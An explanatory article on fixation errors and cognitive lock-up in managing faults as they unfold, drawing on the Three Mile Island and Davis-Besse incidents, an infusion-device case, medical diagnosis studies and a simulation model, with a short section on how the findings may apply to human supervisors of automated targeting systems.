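# Fixation errors and cognitive lock-up in managing faults as they unfold, and what carries over to supervising automated targeting

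## What are fixation errors and cognitive lock-up?

People who run power plants, fly aircraft or give anesthesia sometimes have to deal with a fault while the plant, the aircraft or the patient keeps going. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have described two ways in which this goes wrong. In a fixation error, a person or team fails to revise a diagnosis or plan although cues that could have prompted revision were available, because the immediate context has biased them. In cognitive lock-up, a person stays with one fault or task and neglects others, even more urgent ones. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, a review of how complex systems fail, name the operating teams at the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl nuclear plants among those who seem to have held on to a mistaken account of events. (Eye-tracking researchers also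 speak of fixations. They mean pauses of the eyes on one spot, which are a normal part of seeing.)

### Managing a fault while the process runs

Researchers use the term dynamic fault management for handling a fault while the affected process is still running. If a pump develops a fault while cooling a reactor, the fault goes on causing trouble, the evidence comes in piece by piece, and the operator has to keep the process safe before anyone knows what is wrong. A mechanic repairing a switched-off pump, by contrast, can pause between tests without the fault changing. The operator acts on a provisional situation assessment, which is a current account of what is happening and why. The effects of the action then become new evidence about whether that account was right.

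Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, illustrate this with a leak on the space shuttle. A few minutes into an ascent, a ground controller noticed an unexpected drop in hydraulic fluid in one of the shuttle's auxiliary power units. The controllers immediately recognized a leak but did not know whether it was bad enough to abort the ascent. A quick calculation put the leak rate below the abort limit, so the shuttle continued to orbit. The team then wanted both to learn more about the leak and to protect the affected systems, but these goals conflicted. They settled on a new order for shutting down the power units that would give them more diagnostic information. They then met with the engineers, and some issues that had seemed settled came up again.

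Operators have more work to do as a fault's effects spread. A single fault can set off many alarms as it disturbs connected parts of the system, and operators have to distinguish its effects from those of their own remedies. In *How the cockpit manages anomalies*, Carim, Saurin and Dekker adapted an older model of dynamic fault management to aviation and reported that even a false alarm can start such a cascade. They found that pilots cope by drawing on experience and analogy as well as checklists.

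Operators also have to decide when to commit. If they act early they have little information, but waiting gives the fault time to do damage. Woods and colleagues recall the Apollo 13 mission of 1970, when the flight director Glynn Lunney had to decide whether to close a valve feeding one of the fuel cells. Controllers recommended closing it because oxygen pressure was falling. But they had already shut off another cell, so closing this valve would leave the spacecraft without two-thirds of its power supply even if the pressure recovered. Lunney asked several times whether they were sure before he agreed, and later called this "stalling". Nobody on the ground could know that the explosion had closed both valves 79 minutes earlier.

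### An infusion device that was "off"

Woods and colleagues also describe an incident in heart surgery in which the diagnosis failed but the patient was not harmed. The team had set up five infusion devices, computerized controllers that regulate how fast a drug drips into a patient. When the patient's systolic blood pressure rose above 160 torr (millimeters of mercury), a physician started one of them to deliver sodium nitroprusside, a potent drug that lowers blood pressure. The device sounded an alarm. A valve in the tubing was closed, so the physician opened it and restarted the device, but the alarm soon sounded again. By then the pressure was falling and the drug seemed unnecessary, so the physician pressed the button marked "off". The pressure kept falling, to below 60 torr.

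The explanation came only afterwards. Someone had assembled the device in a way that let the drug run freely, and only the closed valve had held it back. The device detected flow by sensing drops, but with the valve open, the drug ran in a continuous stream with no separate drops. The device therefore gave the same alarm message as before, which seemed to mean that nothing was flowing. The "off" button cut the power but left the drug's path open.

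The physicians were fairly experienced users of these devices. When they looked for the cause of the low pressure, they saw that the device was off and took this to rule it out. They could see little to suggest otherwise. The device's sensor blocked the view of the chamber where the drug would have been visible running, an aluminum shield hid the shrinking bag, and the tubing was hard to trace because several devices were side by side. Meanwhile they treated the low pressure itself. Extra fluid did not help, but repeated injections of two drugs that raise blood pressure did, and the team quickly put the patient on the heart-lung machine. Woods and colleagues call these drugs ideal for counteracting nitroprusside, although the team did not know they were counteracting it. They paid attention to the bags only when someone went to hang a new one, and by then the nitroprusside had almost run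 out.

In this case, treating the consequences mattered more than finding the cause. Switching from diagnosis to keeping the process stable is an important skill in dynamic fault management because it allows time to diagnose the fault later. Since a process can be stabilized without finding the cause, a good outcome is poor evidence of a correct diagnosis.

### When does a wrong diagnosis count as a fixation error?

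Wrong diagnoses are common, and most of them are not fixation errors. Woods and colleagues set out several criteria, which Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, repeat for medicine:

- The initial assessment tends to be appropriate, in the sense that it fits the partial evidence available early on.
- The person or team persists with it over time.
- There are opportunities to revise. These are cues, available or potentially available, that could have started a revision if someone had noticed them and interpreted them properly.
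- The immediate context has biased the people involved. The way the event unfolds brings certain knowledge to mind, and that knowledge colors how they read whatever comes next.

Woods and colleagues treat the bias from context as the defining feature. The opportunities to revise help distinguish a fixation error from ignorance, since an operator who never learned what a reading means could not have used it to revise their assessment. Another sign of fixation is that the right answer seems obvious, even to the person who was fixated, once somebody points it out.

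The infusion incident clearly meets only some of these criteria. "The device is off" was a reasonable thing to believe, the team believed it until the bag was nearly empty, and the label on the button led them away from the real cause. It is less clear that they had opportunities to revise their belief. The level in the bag was a discrepant cue, meaning evidence that did not fit the current situation assessment, but it was behind a shield. Woods and colleagues use the case to show how attention moves during an incident and do not label it a fixation error. The incident is probably best seen as a borderline case in which badly designed equipment caused much of the problem.

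People who already know the outcome have difficulty judging which cue should have alerted someone. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, review experiments showing that people who know how an event ended overestimate what they would have foreseen and what others did foresee, even when warned about this effect. In one of these studies, by Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), anesthesiologists rated care as substandard when the outcome was bad and accepted the same care when the outcome was neutral. Accident reports are therefore weaker evidence of fixation than simulator studies in which the researchers decided beforehand which cues would count.

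Revising an assessment at every new cue would not help either. Many changes in a running process mean nothing, and an operator who follows up every one may never form a coherent picture. When Woods and colleagues wrote, how practitioners balance keeping a coherent picture against revising it was "largely unstudied".

### Three patterns of fixation

Fixated people do not all behave alike. De Keyser and Woods described three patterns in 1990, which Woods and colleagues summarize.

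In "everything but that", the operators consider many hypotheses but never the correct one. They jump from one action to the next without success, and their behavior looks incoherent to an observer. The infusion team partly fit this pattern. They looked for causes of low blood pressure and overlooked the device that was causing it, although their treatment was coherent.

"This and nothing else" is the opposite pattern, in which operators get stuck on one strategy or goal. For example, an anesthetist might attribute high pressure in a patient's airway to a spasm and keep giving a drug that widens the airways, when the breathing tube is actually blocked. Observers can easily spot this pattern because of the repetition. The operators themselves often notice that nothing is improving, but carry on.

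In the "everything is O.K." pattern, operators do not react to the change, and they discount the signs of trouble or explain them away. Cook and Woods give the example of a pulse oximeter, a sensor that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood, showing 80%. This reading is ambiguous because the sensor can be unreliable when circulation is poor. An anesthetist who blames the sensor may be right, but has fallen into the pattern if they keep blaming it while the patient's color changes and other monitors start to show signs of the same problem. Avoiding this is difficult because effective diagnosis requires people to ignore some cues that don't fit, especially where false alarms are frequent.

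### Cognitive lock-up is a different problem

Fixation errors concern what people believe about a fault or intend to do about it, while cognitive lock-up concerns the faults they are not working on. The term "cognitive lock-up" comes from Moray and Rotenberg. In their 1989 experiment, participants took much longer to turn to a second fault in a simulated plant than to the first. In *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering*, Mioch, Looije and Neerincx (2010) adopt their definition of it as operators' tendency to deal with disturbances sequentially.

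A person in cognitive lock-up may diagnose every problem correctly but deal with them in the wrong order. Singh (2025), in *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, recounts one such scenario from a European research project that modeled pilot error. A pilot is watching a thunderstorm near the destination when an engine develops a fault. The pilot recognizes the failure but keeps watching the storm for a while before dealing with the engine.

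Taking faults one at a time can be sensible. An operator who breaks off to deal with a second fault may forget important aspects of the first (Stanton, 1994, *Alarm initiated activities*). Working this way becomes dangerous when the more urgent fault has to wait.

Authors often merge the two concepts. Woods and colleagues give "cognitive lockup" as another name for fixation. Singh starts from Moray and Rotenberg's definition and applies it mainly to pilots who continue an unstable landing approach instead of climbing away for another attempt, which is persistence with a plan. *Why pilots sometimes persist when it’s safer to stop*, The Aeronautical Journal's 2026 post about Singh's article, also blends the two. Authors also disagree about the standard example, the 1972 crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, whose crew was occupied with a landing-gear problem while the aircraft lost altitude.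 Mioch and colleagues call it the most famous case of lock-up, but Singh thinks it better illustrates distraction and a failure to detect the descent. The boundary was evidently still unsettled in late 2025, since Singh calls for controlled studies to separate lock-up from attentional fixation.

The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A colleague who questions the diagnosis may help a crew recover from a fixation error. A crew that has diagnosed one fault correctly but left a worse one unattended needs someone to take over one of the two. The problems can also occur together, for instance when operators stay with one fault because they wrongly believe the rest of the plant is fine.

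Several better-known terms overlap with fixation error. None of them requires a second, neglected task, and this sets them all apart from cognitive lock-up.

- Anchoring is the pull of a starting value on a later judgment. It can affect a single estimate, with no event unfolding over time.
- Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favor evidence for what one already believes. It can keep a fixation error going, but a team can also fixate because it never notices the evidence.
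- Premature closure, a term from medicine, means accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly. A fixation error lies in what happens later, when contrary evidence is available and the diagnosis stays.
- Plan continuation means carrying on with the original plan after the situation has come to require another. It is a fixation error when context has blinded the crew to the change, but crews may also see the change clearly and press on for reasons of fuel or schedule.

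### The person who supervises a targeting system

A targeting supervisor is a person who approves, vetoes or monitors a system that finds, classifies or engages targets. The system keeps a track for each object it detects, which is a running record of the object's position, movement and assigned identity. In one of the two main supervisory roles, the supervisor must approve each engagement before the system attacks. In the other, the supervisor monitors the system, which goes ahead unless the supervisor vetoes the engagement in time.

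A supervisor fixated on the belief that an airliner is a hostile aircraft will let the attack go ahead, either by approving it or, if the system attacks without approval, by failing to stop it. The effect of lock-up depends on which role the supervisor has. If the system needs approval and the supervisor is absorbed in one track, the other tracks wait and a real attacker may get through. A system that doesn't need approval engages those tracks without anyone having looked at them.

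It is unclear whether research on fault management applies to someone supervising automated targeting, because its concepts come from people who diagnose faults in plants, aircraft and patients. But the situations have a good deal in common, since evidence about a track also arrives over time and several tracks can compete for attention. At least one study has also applied the concept of lock-up to people who supervise automation. *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), a news report on that study in the journal *Human Factors*, describes a correlation between lock-up in these operators and their working memory and ability to sustain attention.

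An important difference is that the machine usually supplies the first diagnosis. A supervisor may follow it instead of looking for evidence, which is automation bias, and may then have no assessment of their own to revise. Cook and Woods raise a similar problem when they ask how much evidence a practitioner needs before overruling a machine whose recommendation differs from the practitioner's own evaluation, but they leave the question open. The machine's advice can also add to the work. Woods and Patterson report that early diagnostic expert systems explained their conclusions only after reaching them, when practitioners were busiest and had to reconcile the explanation with everything else on their displays, and that many practitioners ignored the systems. Bainbridge (1983) argued that a person who takes over from industrial automation usually does so when something is already wrong, and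 so needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

The ways of gaining time also differ. The surgical team could maintain a patient's blood pressure without knowing why it had dropped. A supervisor who is unsure about a track can withhold approval or use the veto, but this is safe only if the object is not about to attack.

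## Why did the Three Mile Island crew miss an open valve for more than two hours?

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped from the reactor for more than two hours while the operators believed the valve was shut. They also believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. Much of the core was uncovered and badly damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need For Change* (1979), concluded that without human failures this would have been a minor incident.

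The crew's mistaken belief about the valve fits the definition of a fixation error fairly well. But their mistaken belief about the water came mostly from their training, and a crew at another plant had acted on the same belief 18 months earlier.

### The pressurizer and its valves

The reactor heated water, called coolant, under enough pressure to keep it liquid at several hundred degrees. The coolant flowed through steam generators, where its heat boiled a separate supply of water, called feedwater. The steam from the feedwater drove the turbine.

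A tank called the pressurizer kept the coolant at the right pressure. Its lower part held water and was open to the rest of the coolant system. Its upper part held steam, which cushioned changes in pressure because it compresses easily. Operators also used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the whole system contained, since no instrument measured the level in the reactor. This worked as long as the rest of the system contained no steam.

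The relief valve was on top of the pressurizer and opened automatically when the pressure rose too high. The steam then went through a drain pipe to a tank on the floor of the sealed containment building around the reactor. If the relief valve failed to close, operators could stop the flow with a backup called the block valve. If the system lost pressure, high-pressure injection pumps would start automatically and add about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.

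Operators had learned in training to keep the system from "going solid", which means filling completely with water, with no steam left in the pressurizer. Without that cushion of steam, pressure is harder to control and the system may be damaged.

### Why the level rose while the reactor was losing water

The accident began 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m., when the pumps supplying feedwater stopped. The coolant could no longer get rid of its heat, so it expanded, and the pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi). The relief valve opened, as it should have. After eight seconds the reactor shut itself down, which left only the heat from radioactive decay, and the pressure fell. At 13 seconds the pressure reached 2,205 psi, where the valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

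At first the level in the pressurizer dropped because the coolant was shrinking as it cooled. The operators turned on a pump to make up for this, and by 48 seconds more water was entering the system than leaving it, so the level began to rise. Meanwhile, the emergency feedwater pumps had started, but a closed valve on each of their two lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators, which boiled dry after a minute and 45 seconds. The coolant then heated up and expanded, which pushed the level higher.

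The pressurizer level was a fair guide to the amount of liquid in the system until about five and a half minutes into the accident. Water boils at about 650°F at 2,200 psi, but at about 545°F at 1,000 psi. As the pressure dropped, the boiling point fell to the temperature of the coolant, and water inside the reactor started turning to steam. Steam takes up much more room than the water it comes from, so the bubbles pushed water that should have covered the core into the pressurizer, and the level kept rising.

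The position of the leak mattered too. When coolant escapes from a part of the system that is full of water, the pressure and the pressurizer level usually fall together. But the relief valve opened into the steam at the top of the pressurizer, where a leak lowers the pressure and draws water up toward the opening.

In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped, over a third of what the system could hold. That averages 320 gallons a minute, roughly a third of what the injection pumps could add at full flow. The President's Commission found that full injection would have prevented core damage even with the relief valve stuck open.

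### What the crew saw and how they explained it

The shift supervisor William Zewe, the shift foreman Fred Scheimann, and the control room operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust had to deal with the first stage of the accident. The panel light for the relief valve went out when it should have, but this showed only that the valve had lost the electric power that opened it. The crew had no direct indication of the valve's position, and they took the dark light to mean that the valve was shut.

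At about 4:02 the injection pumps started automatically. About two and a half minutes later Frederick shut one down and throttled the other, cutting the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later told the President's Commission that the rising level "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive". The crew also began to drain coolant from the system on purpose.

The pressure was falling all this time, which did not fit a system about to overfill, and the crew had no real explanation for it. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and was just as puzzled, because he had never seen the pressurizer level so high with the pressure so low. The operators later described the accident as a combination of events they had never encountered in the plant or in simulator training.

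The crew did find one fault eight minutes into the accident, when somebody noticed that no feedwater was reaching the steam generators. Faust found the two closed valves and opened them. The missing feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome, but it added to the confusion while the crew looked for the main problem.

The best clue to the open valve was the temperature of its drain pipe. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the relief valve was open, and another told operators to close the block valve once the pipe reached 130°F. Zewe remembered readings of around 230°F, and recorded values reached 285°F. The crew had two explanations for the heat. The relief valve or one of its neighbors had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe was normally hot, at about 198°F in the logs that Zewe reviewed after the accident. The valve had also just opened, and Zewe expected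 the pipe to take a while to cool. Both explanations were plausible at first, but the second became less so over time. The pipe had also been well above the 130°F limit before the accident, so the crew was already used to running the plant despite this warning.

More evidence came from the containment building. At 4:11 an alarm indicated high water in the sump, the pit at the bottom of the building where leaks collect. Steam and water from the relief valve had filled the drain tank and spilled over. At 4:15 the tank's rupture disc, which is designed to break under excess pressure, burst and released more water. The crew did not connect these events with the relief valve. Around 4:20 Frederick heard by telephone that the sump held more than six feet of water, and the control room computer showed the same figure. He did not know where the water had come from. Since it might be radioactive,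 he sensibly recommended switching off the pumps that were sending it to another building, and they were switched off at about 4:39.

Temperature and pressure in the containment building were also rising quickly, so the operators turned on its cooling equipment and fans. At 4:20 instruments outside the core were counting more neutrons than normal, a sign that steam had replaced some of the water there, but the crew did not recognize what this meant.

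Shortly after 5:00 the four pumps that circulated the coolant began to shake badly because they were pumping steam along with water. The crew feared damage to the pumps and piping, so they followed their training and stopped two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. This ended the forced flow of water through the core. By about 6:00 radiation alarms in the containment building gave the first evidence that some of the fuel rods had ruptured.

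The crew responded to most of these cues but treated them separately. They attributed the hot drain pipe to an old leak, saw the vibration as a danger to the pumps, and thought the containment building needed cooling because it was warm. A stuck-open relief valve would have explained all three problems.

Conditions in the control room made it hard for the crew to put the evidence together. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Faust said of the alarm panel, "It wasn't giving us any useful information." The President's Commission reported that some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, several instruments went off scale, and the alarm printer fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point.

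### The question nobody asked

Brian Mehler, a shift supervisor, came in that morning for the next shift and had the crew close the block valve. Published timelines put this at 6:18 or 6:22. The loss of coolant stopped and the pressure started to rise.

It is not entirely clear why the crew shut the valve when they did. Frederick testified that an incoming shift supervisor suggested it, which would make this a case of a fresh viewpoint, in which someone who has not been through the event sees what the crew has missed. But Frederick also testified that he and his colleagues closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do. In that case it was a last resort, and it worked without anyone having diagnosed the problem. Both accounts could be true if Mehler, the supervisor, made the suggestion and the others agreed because they had run out of ideas.

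A third possible reason the crew closed the valve is a conference call shortly after 6:00 between Kunder, two managers of the utility, and Leland Rogers, the site representative of Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor. Rogers recalled asking whether the block valve was shut. Kunder did not know, so he sent someone to find out and was told that it was. The question may have prompted the crew to close the valve, or they may have closed it just before.

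Nobody asked when the block valve had been closed. If it had been shut from the start, the relief valve could not have caused a serious leak, and the answer Rogers received was reassuring. If it had been open until a few minutes earlier, the reactor might have been losing water for more than two hours and would need refilling immediately. The operators did not realize until more than four hours into the accident that the loss of water could uncover the core.

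Closing the valve did not replace the water that had escaped. The top of the core was already uncovered by 6:15, and at 6:48 as much as two-thirds of its 12-foot height may have been above the water. The operators turned the injection pumps back up at about 7:20, but only for 18 minutes.

### The same fault at Davis-Besse in 1977

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. On September 24, 1977, a false signal from a safety system closed a feedwater valve and cut off water to one of the steam generators. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recorded the sequence in *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*. The relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. Within six minutes the coolant had reached its boiling point, and the pressurizer level rose to its maximum. Pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 psi in about 21 minutes,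 according to another NRC summary.

The crew turned off high-pressure injection, as the operators at Three Mile Island later would. But they realized that the relief valve was open, and they closed the block valve after about 20 to 25 minutes. There were no serious consequences.

Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor that day. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he recalls that about 300 of the control room's roughly 800 alarms were flashing within five minutes, and that other concerns kept interrupting his attempts to work out what the pressure was doing. "I can only have one conversation with myself at a time," he writes. It was his first reactor shutdown at a commercial plant, so his only expectation was that the plant would behave as he had learned in training, and he became suspicious when it didn't. He credits his eventual success to a slow period when he stayed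 back from the panels while his crew handled the smaller problems and his boss took over one of the pump controls. He thinks the crew at Three Mile Island hardly ever got such a break.

This is one man's explanation, given more than 35 years later. Davis-Besse was also running at only 9 percent power, compared with 97 percent at Three Mile Island, so its crew had much less heat to remove. Still, Davis-Besse is the closest thing to a comparison case. The two crews had similar equipment and the same kind of training, and they made the same mistake about injection, but the Davis-Besse crew found the open valve much sooner.

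### Did the operators simply do what they had learned?

Derivan attributes the mistake about injection to Babcock & Wilcox, which taught operators to cut back injection when the pressurizer level rose. That was correct for a small leak from the water-filled parts of the system, but he says neither the company nor the rest of the industry understood that a leak from the steam at the top of the pressurizer would make the coolant boil and drive the level up. Operators who let the system fill completely with water would fail the company's certification exam. The company's simulator did not show the level moving in the right direction once the coolant boiled, a defect the company fixed within a month of the accident.

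He compares the operators to a driver trained on a simulator that rewards turning the wheel the wrong way in a skid. The driver does the same on a real icy road, crashes, and gets the blame.

About a dozen operators at two plants, including all five licensed operators involved at Davis-Besse, made the same decision and thought it was right. After the Davis-Besse event, a Babcock & Wilcox employee named Kelly raised the question of operators stopping injection too early. A colleague named Walters consulted the company's training department and replied on November 10, 1977. In the memo, which Derivan discusses, Walters defended the Davis-Besse crew's response as consistent with their training and assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a loss of coolant. So at least some of the company's own staff shared the operators' mistaken idea, even after it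 had failed in a real plant.

But some people had understood the problem before the accident. The President's Commission found that an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another utility, had analyzed the combination of rising level and falling pressure more than a year earlier. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this error. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote 13 months before the accident that operators needed clear instructions, and warned that an event like the one at Davis-Besse could uncover the core of a reactor at full power. None of this reached the utilities as new guidance.

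Official investigators largely agreed that the operators' training was inadequate. The Essex Corporation, the human factors consultants to an NRC inquiry led by Mitchell Rogovin, concluded that the operators "were exposed to training material but they certainly were not trained". They had practiced running the plant on simulators but lacked skill in diagnosis and in forming hypotheses. The President's Commission also criticized the written procedures. The one for a stuck-open relief valve left out the fact that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve.

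Derivan disagrees with the investigators about blame. He believes that both the Rogovin inquiry and the President's Commission let "operator error" stand as the main cause to avoid harder questions about the industry, but he speculates about their motives without offering evidence. The President's Commission was less harsh on the operators than this suggests. It accepted that they could have prevented the damage by leaving the injection on, but said that calling this operator error did not address the fundamental causes. It put more weight on the training, the confusing procedures and the failure to pass on the lessons of Davis-Besse.

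### Was it a fixation error?

The crew's belief that the relief valve was shut meets all the criteria that Woods and colleagues set out. It was reasonable at first, because the light had gone out at the right time and the valve normally closed by itself. The crew held it for more than two hours. The context also shaped how they read later evidence, because a history of small leaks gave them a ready explanation for a hot drain pipe.

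The crew also had opportunities to revise their diagnosis. Hindsight may make the neutron count look more telling than it was among 100 alarms. Hindsight is less of a concern with the drain-pipe temperature, because the procedures had set the warning values before the accident and the crew noticed the readings, discussed them and explained them away. The water in the sump was a weaker clue because it indicated a leak but not its location. The accident was a garden-path problem, in which the early, strong signs pointed to the wrong answer and the later ones to the right answer. The crew's behavior resembles the "everything but that" pattern, since they tried one remedy after another and left the relief valve alone.

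The belief that the reactor had plenty of water is harder to call a fixation error, because it seems to reflect a gap in knowledge more than a failure to revise. The crew also persisted with this belief while the pressure visibly fell, but they may not have known what the falling pressure meant. Readers of Derivan's article have asked why nobody consulted a steam table, which lists the boiling point of water at each pressure and would have shown that the coolant was boiling. Derivan replies that he cannot remember any training of that period, in the navy or afterwards, that discussed boiling in this kind of reactor's coolant system.

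The Davis-Besse crew were still mistaken about injection after they had correctly diagnosed the fault. Derivan writes that they understood why the level was off the scale but were reluctant to restart the pumps, because the level was still high and they had been trained to go by it. Since a crew can make the correct diagnosis and still hold back water, the long delay in refilling the reactor at Three Mile Island does not prove that Mehler closed the block valve without suspecting a leak.

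The two beliefs probably supported each other. An operator who sees a full pressurizer has little reason to look for a leak, and one who thinks the relief valve is shut has little reason to distrust the level. But correcting either belief in time would have been enough. Full injection would have kept the core covered even with the relief valve open, and closing the block valve early would have kept most of the water in. Bad training explains why the crew cut the injection, but not why they left the block valve open for so long, since the Davis-Besse crew had learned the same rules and closed theirs in less than half an hour.

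## What kinds of event make a wrong diagnosis hard to give up?

In 1988 Johnson, Moen and Thompson defined garden-path problems, like the one at Three Mile Island, as those in which the cues to a wrong answer come first and are usually stronger than the cues to the right one. Woods and colleagues quote their explanation that people get such problems wrong by applying a method that "works most of the time" to a class of problems it doesn't suit.

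People diagnosing a fault usually let the most distinctive early signs suggest an explanation, then check later evidence against it. This is much quicker than considering every possible fault, and it normally gives the right answer. Woods and Cook call such behavior locally rational, meaning that it makes sense given what the person has seen, what comes to mind and which goals they are balancing. If so, the events are worth studying as well as the people. Some events mislead through the order and strength of their cues. Others involve masking, in which something hides or imitates the fault's symptoms.

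### Heart specialists on a garden path

The idea goes back at least to Johnson and Thompson's *Strolling Down the Garden Path* (1981), which concerns tasks that lead experts into error. Around the same time, their research group tested it on people who diagnose heart disease in children. In *LCS*, Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues gave four real cases to 12 people at the University of Minnesota Medical School. Four were students who had just finished a six-week course in the subject, four were trainees, and four were experts, two of whom had practiced for more than 20 years. Each person read a patient's file aloud, one finding at a time, and said what they were thinking. They could look back but not skip ahead.

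The patient in the first case had a narrowing just below the aortic valve, through which blood leaves the heart. A narrowing of the valve itself is much more common. A vibration in the chest and a murmur both suggested the common disease, but according to the file there was no click, the sound a narrowed valve makes as it opens. The missing click was strong evidence against the common disease. Eight of the 12, including two of the experts, still chose it as their final diagnosis.

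Of the eight who went wrong, two students thought the missing click supported their diagnosis. Another student and a trainee did not connect it with the diagnosis. The other four (a student, a trainee and the two less experienced experts) correctly counted the missing click against the common disease but kept that disease as their answer.

The student and the trainee in this last group became more confident again when an X-ray showed a prominent aorta, the artery above the valve. They seem to have believed that an enlarged aorta causes the click, so once they had evidence of one, they stopped worrying that the click was missing. The student suggested that its absence might be the examining doctor's subjective impression. In fact, a narrowed valve causes the click and the enlarged aorta separately, so both should have been present. Their introductory textbook had stated, or at least strongly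 implied, that the enlarged aorta causes the click.

These results don't fully fit the garden-path theory. Woods and colleagues write that garden-path errors do not come from gaps in knowledge, but Feltovich and colleagues trace many of the errors to such gaps. Both are probably right about some of the diagnosticians. At least two of the eight did not know what a missing click means, so theirs were not fixation errors. The four who understood that the missing click counted against their diagnosis are more likely to have made them. Recall was also a problem. Nothing in the case brought the correct disease to mind for six of the eight, although all six could describe it when the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

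The third case was a common disease with no conflicting findings, and all 12 people diagnosed it correctly. This fits the claim that their method usually works.

The two most experienced experts solved the first case in different ways. One named all three forms of the narrowing as soon as the first strong cue appeared. The other assumed the common form "until proved otherwise" and dropped it at the next finding, the missing click. Committing early was therefore not a mistake in itself, at least for someone who could recognize contrary evidence and had alternatives ready.

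A misleading cue can also come later in a case. In the second case, the file mentioned early that the patient's skin was slightly blue, which ruled out most of the similar diseases. An X-ray later showed a classic sign of one of the diseases that the blue skin had ruled out. Two experts correctly counted the blue skin against this disease but chose it anyway, probably because the X-ray sign was so striking. Only four of the 12 got this case right.

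The study was small, and the participants were reading files. Unlike people managing a fault in a running process, they could think without their patients getting worse, and they could go back to any finding they had overlooked.

### How weak cues can fail to add up

One weak cue should not overturn a well-supported diagnosis. Less obviously, someone can reasonably reject one weak cue after another and end up badly wrong, as the following example illustrates with invented numbers.

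Suppose an operator has to decide between two faults, A and B. A is four times as common, so the odds start at 4:1 in its favor. An early cue is five times as likely under A as under B, which raises the odds to 20:1. But the fault is actually B, and each later cue is twice as likely under B as under A, so each should halve the odds for A.

An operator who gives every cue its full weight will still slightly favor A after four cues, at 1.25:1, but will switch to B at the fifth. A more skeptical operator might give each cue half its logarithmic weight, dividing the odds by the square root of 2, or about 1.41, and so switch at the ninth. If the cues arrive three minutes apart, the skepticism delays the switch by 12 minutes.

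A third operator considers each cue separately. A single cue would only reduce the odds from 20:1 to 10:1, so A still looks far more likely, and the operator dismisses the cue as noise. When the next cue arrives, the operator starts again from 20:1 and dismisses that one too, and so never switches.

| Later cues so far | Full weight | Half weight | Each cue dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20:1 for A | 20:1 for A | 20:1 for A |
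| 4 | 1.25:1 for A | 5:1 for A | 20:1 for A |
| 5 | 1.6:1 for B | 3.5:1 for A | 20:1 for A |
| 8 | 12.8:1 for B | 1.25:1 for A | 20:1 for A |
| 9 | 25.6:1 for B | 1.1:1 for B | 20:1 for A |

The third operator is right that A is still the better bet after the first contrary cue, but wrong to go back to the old odds afterwards. By the tenth cue, the evidence favors B by about 51:1, yet this operator is as confident in A as at the start.

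The second operator's mistake is partly inconsistency. Someone who also gave the early cue half weight would switch at the seventh cue instead of the ninth. People who have accepted a diagnosis may find it hard to be as skeptical of the evidence that led them to it as they are of later evidence.

Discounting later cues can also be correct. The calculation assumes that the cues are independent, given the fault. Five alarms that all depend on one sensor may provide little more evidence than one, and an operator who treated them as five independent cues would abandon a good diagnosis too easily. The example shows that the same contrary evidence can lead to a late switch, or to none, depending on how people weigh each piece. It cannot show how any particular crew reasoned, because real operators rarely know such odds.

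### Expected changes and unexplained ones

In a running process, operators also have to decide which changes need explaining. According to Woods and colleagues (1994), an operator's provisional assessment creates expectations about what will happen next, and a reading that conflicts with them attracts attention and prompts an investigation. But a wrong assessment also creates expectations, and a symptom that happens to match them will not seem to need explaining.

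In *The Cognitive Environment Simulation as a Tool for Modeling Human Performance*, Woods, Pople and Roth (1990) built a computer program that works this way and connected it to a simulated nuclear plant. The program received 188 plant readings every ten seconds. It calculated whether the influences it had already identified could fully account for each change, and searched for a fault only if they could not. When the reactor shut down, the program added the normal effects of a shutdown to its predictions and did not look for other causes of them.

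The researchers tested the program on a broken tube in a steam generator. These tubes carry the reactor's coolant, so a break lets radioactive water through to the steam side. In the simple version of the event, the program detected ten seconds after the break that the pressurizer level was falling slightly too fast. Radiation on the steam side, a very specific sign of a broken tube, confirmed the break within two minutes.

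In the harder version, the power failed for about a minute. This stopped the normal flow of vapor past the radiation sensors, so the alarm never sounded. The researchers also added a small leak in the seals of the coolant pumps, which could explain part of the fall in the pressurizer level and so made the broken tube harder to recognize. But the program had been given the information that a seal leak can lower the level only moderately. The level was falling faster than a seal leak could explain, so the program looked for a second cause and found both faults.

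The researchers also ran the program with less knowledge about seal leaks, to imitate less experienced operators. They expected that such operators might blame the seal leak for too much and find the broken tube late or not at all. They report that the program's behavior changed in plausible ways when they changed its knowledge or the complexity of the event.

Real crews also had difficulty without the radiation alarm. When it works, operators take about a minute on average to diagnose a broken tube. In an earlier experiment, six experienced crews dealt with a broken tube after a power failure, without the alarm but also without the seal leak. All of them first thought they were seeing a variation on a normal shutdown. Five crews realized after 5 to 11 minutes that something else was wrong, but one kept to its first assessment for 20 minutes. Most then suspected a leak into the containment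 building and looked for signs of one, but found none. Five of the six crews finally identified the broken tube because a steam generator was filling up although they were pumping little or no water into it.

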